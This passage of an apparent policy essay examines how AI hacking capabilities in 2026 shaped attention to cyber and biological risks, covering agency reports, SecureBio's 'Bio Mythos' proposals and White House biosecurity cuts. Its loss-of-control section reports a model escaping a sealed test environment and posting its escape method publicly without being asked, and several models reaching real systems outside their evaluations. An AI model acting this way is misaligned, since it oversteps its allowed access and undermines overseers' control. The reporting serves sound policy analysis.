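Three weeks later the agency said AI-assisted attacks had already shown "a marked rise" since September (*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin, 2026). It described attackers combining hacking software, originally made for authorised security tests, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. One of these tools was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. The agency had seen no new kinds of weakness and thought ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

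This report seems to conflict with the one from early November, when experts had seen no increase in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, but both may be right. The attackers were using old weaknesses that organisations had failed to fix, so attacks could increase without anyone exploiting the flaws that Mythos and its successors had found. The agency may also have needed a few weeks to collect its reports.

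Thresholds at Anthropic or OpenAI would have done little about attackers who use open models. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a Chinese model that anyone can download. In June the model was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 had been in February, and it did not refuse any of ten exploit-development tasks. Restricting the best models can therefore give defenders some months, but hospitals and companies still have to use that time to repair their systems. If preparation failed in the autumn, the failure was mainly in this repair work, and biological testing at AI companies had taken hardly any money or staff from hospital IT departments.

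### Whether biology lost ground

CAISI's report is weak evidence that the attention given to hacking came at biology's expense. It directly measured how well GLM-5.2 could hack, but for biology it reported only how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, without checking whether the answers were right. This difference may not reflect a change in priorities, because a government has good reason not to publish a ranking of downloadable models by their usefulness to bioterrorists.

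Elsewhere, biology remained as prominent as before or became more so. Anthropic's policy still had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The company had written that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic training make a known weapon, but by Mythos 5.1 it had decided that its model could.

Former officials also kept making the case. In August, a Harvard team led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, formerly President Biden's homeland security adviser, published a long report on biological threats. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has whole chapters on detecting an outbreak, tracing its source and responding to it, as well as preventing one. In October, a former White House biosecurity head asked for clear triggers for action before a crisis, in place of voluntary safeguards (Panjabi,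 2026, *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*).

In August, Anthropic loosened the biological safeguards on its most powerful model after scientists complained that they were too strict. A classifier that blocks fewer harmless questions may still block the dangerous ones, so the change does not show that Anthropic had become less worried about biological misuse.

### The "Bio Mythos" argument

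In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio, the non-profit that writes many of the biological tests, calls Glasswing an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company's good conduct. It contrasts this with the Fable order, in which officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to shut foreigners out. SecureBio argues that a model that gains dangerous biological abilities could provoke the same improvisation, in a field where people understand the danger less well and the harm can spread by itself.

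The essay proposes that the government require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses, and protect developers from some legal liability if they submit to testing and fix any problems found. It also proposes that technical bodies standardise the tests so that scores are comparable between models and over time, and that developers keep advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default, under one national system instead of each company's own rules.

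SecureBio presents an index that combines several biological benchmarks into one score as evidence that the moment is coming. The score has clearly risen over time, although some newer models score below older ones in the same family because added safeguards make them refuse risky questions. A reader commenting on the essay asked how anyone would show that a higher score makes a beginner more dangerous in a real laboratory. The largest laboratory trial found no significant help from models that already did very well on such benchmarks.

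SecureBio partly concedes the point, since it expects biological danger to emerge gradually, with no single clear line, because someone still has to do the physical work. That weakens the comparison with Mythos, which persuaded people by finding real flaws that engineers could inspect and repair. Nobody can safely give an equivalent demonstration with a pathogen, so there might never be a biological "moment" that settles the argument.

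This difficulty is also the best reason to follow SecureBio's advice. If no event short of an outbreak will be decisive, officials need to agree in advance how to act under uncertainty. But the Fable order showed that there was no procedure for dangerous abilities of any kind, and most of SecureBio's remedies are specific to biology. An office that could judge only biological tests would not have helped in June. SecureBio would also benefit from a rule requiring more biological tests, although it was making this case long before Mythos.

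Kuran and Sunstein's account of availability suggests why the phrase is effective. Officials who had just lived through a hacking scare could easily imagine another crisis, so danger in a different field seemed more likely to them. We can learn something from the example about how governments behave in a crisis, but almost nothing about whether a chatbot can help someone grow a virus.

### Fewer people to defend against an outbreak

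While companies were adding biological tests, the White House was losing the staff who would have acted on the results. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a Washington Post report from August 2026, is based largely on interviews with anonymous former officials. They said a team of up to 30 people worked on biosecurity at the end of Biden's term. The team shrank rapidly after President Trump returned to office, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time worker from RAND and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field.

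The White House also removed all staff from its pandemic preparedness office, then revived the office when Ebola spread in Africa in the spring. Federal biosecurity spending peaked in 2024 and fell slightly the next year, according to the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank. A White House official told the newspaper that the administration's commitment was "clear and ongoing" and that it was strengthening inadequate Biden-era policies. The official did not answer questions about staff.

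One of those policies set rules for how companies that sell synthetic DNA screen buyers. Trump had asked for a new version by August 2025, but it had still not appeared a year after that deadline. It was out by November 2026, but it covers only federally funded science, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. Screening restricts access to materials rather than information, so it may still stop an attacker who gets past a chatbot's safeguards, and it becomes more important as models improve.

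The cuts had political causes, and there is no sign that AI testing brought them about. But they show that different kinds of attention to pathogens may not increase together. AI companies can measure a danger more carefully while the government becomes less able to deal with it.

AI's hacking ability seems to have helped draw government attention to biological risks. The administration had opposed oversight of unreleased models until the spring, when it saw what they could do to computer networks. By August, OpenAI had held a series of briefings on biological risks for the White House and half a dozen agencies, and Politico had reported a new initiative involving the White House's cybersecurity office and a senior health official.

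### Models that acted outside their tests

Concern about loss of control also grew that autumn, again in response to events. In one early test, researchers had asked a version of Mythos Preview to escape from a sealed-off computer and send one of them a message. It escaped and sent the researcher an unexpected email. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic stressed that the model had not reached its own weights or the company's internal systems, and that the final version behaved better.

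The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argued that policymakers should worry about malicious users but also treat such behaviour as a warning about loss of control. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside their tests during security evaluations. Martin reported that most got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed passwords. None of these episodes was a catastrophe, but they gave people worried about loss of control a set of incidents to investigate, which they had previously lacked.

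### Do agendas wait for events?

The events of 2026 support two accounts of how a threat gets attention. Agendas may follow evidence as it accumulates, in which case work on hacking should have grown steadily before April 2026. Or they may stay fixed until something dramatic happens, in which case the work should have changed little before then and increased rapidly afterward.

The first account fits people who test models fairly well. The British institute had been making its hacking tests harder for three years. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, the blogger foxphilip notes that the *International AI Safety Report* treated AI hacking as largely hypothetical in 2025, but its 2026 edition, published before Mythos, described real incidents.

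The American government fits the second, since it changed its position on oversight within months of seeing the new models. Anthropic fits neither completely. It changed its practice at once, with a restricted release and new classifiers, and by October it had three levels of access for security professionals. But it left its list of formal thresholds unchanged, so it responded to this threat without promising in writing to respond to the next one.

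Neither account explains why pathogens reached the top of the agenda without any AI-assisted outbreak. When companies were writing their first policies, a frightening scenario was enough to get a threat included. Adding a threat to an established list seems to take more, and even Mythos did not lead Anthropic to do so.

Waiting for events to prove that a threat is real is also much less dangerous for some threats than for others. Mythos Preview's demonstration did little harm because engineers could repair the flaws it found. A trial on consenting volunteers could demonstrate manipulation with similarly little harm, if companies chose to run and publish one. The first proof that everyone accepts of the danger from engineered pathogens might be an epidemic.
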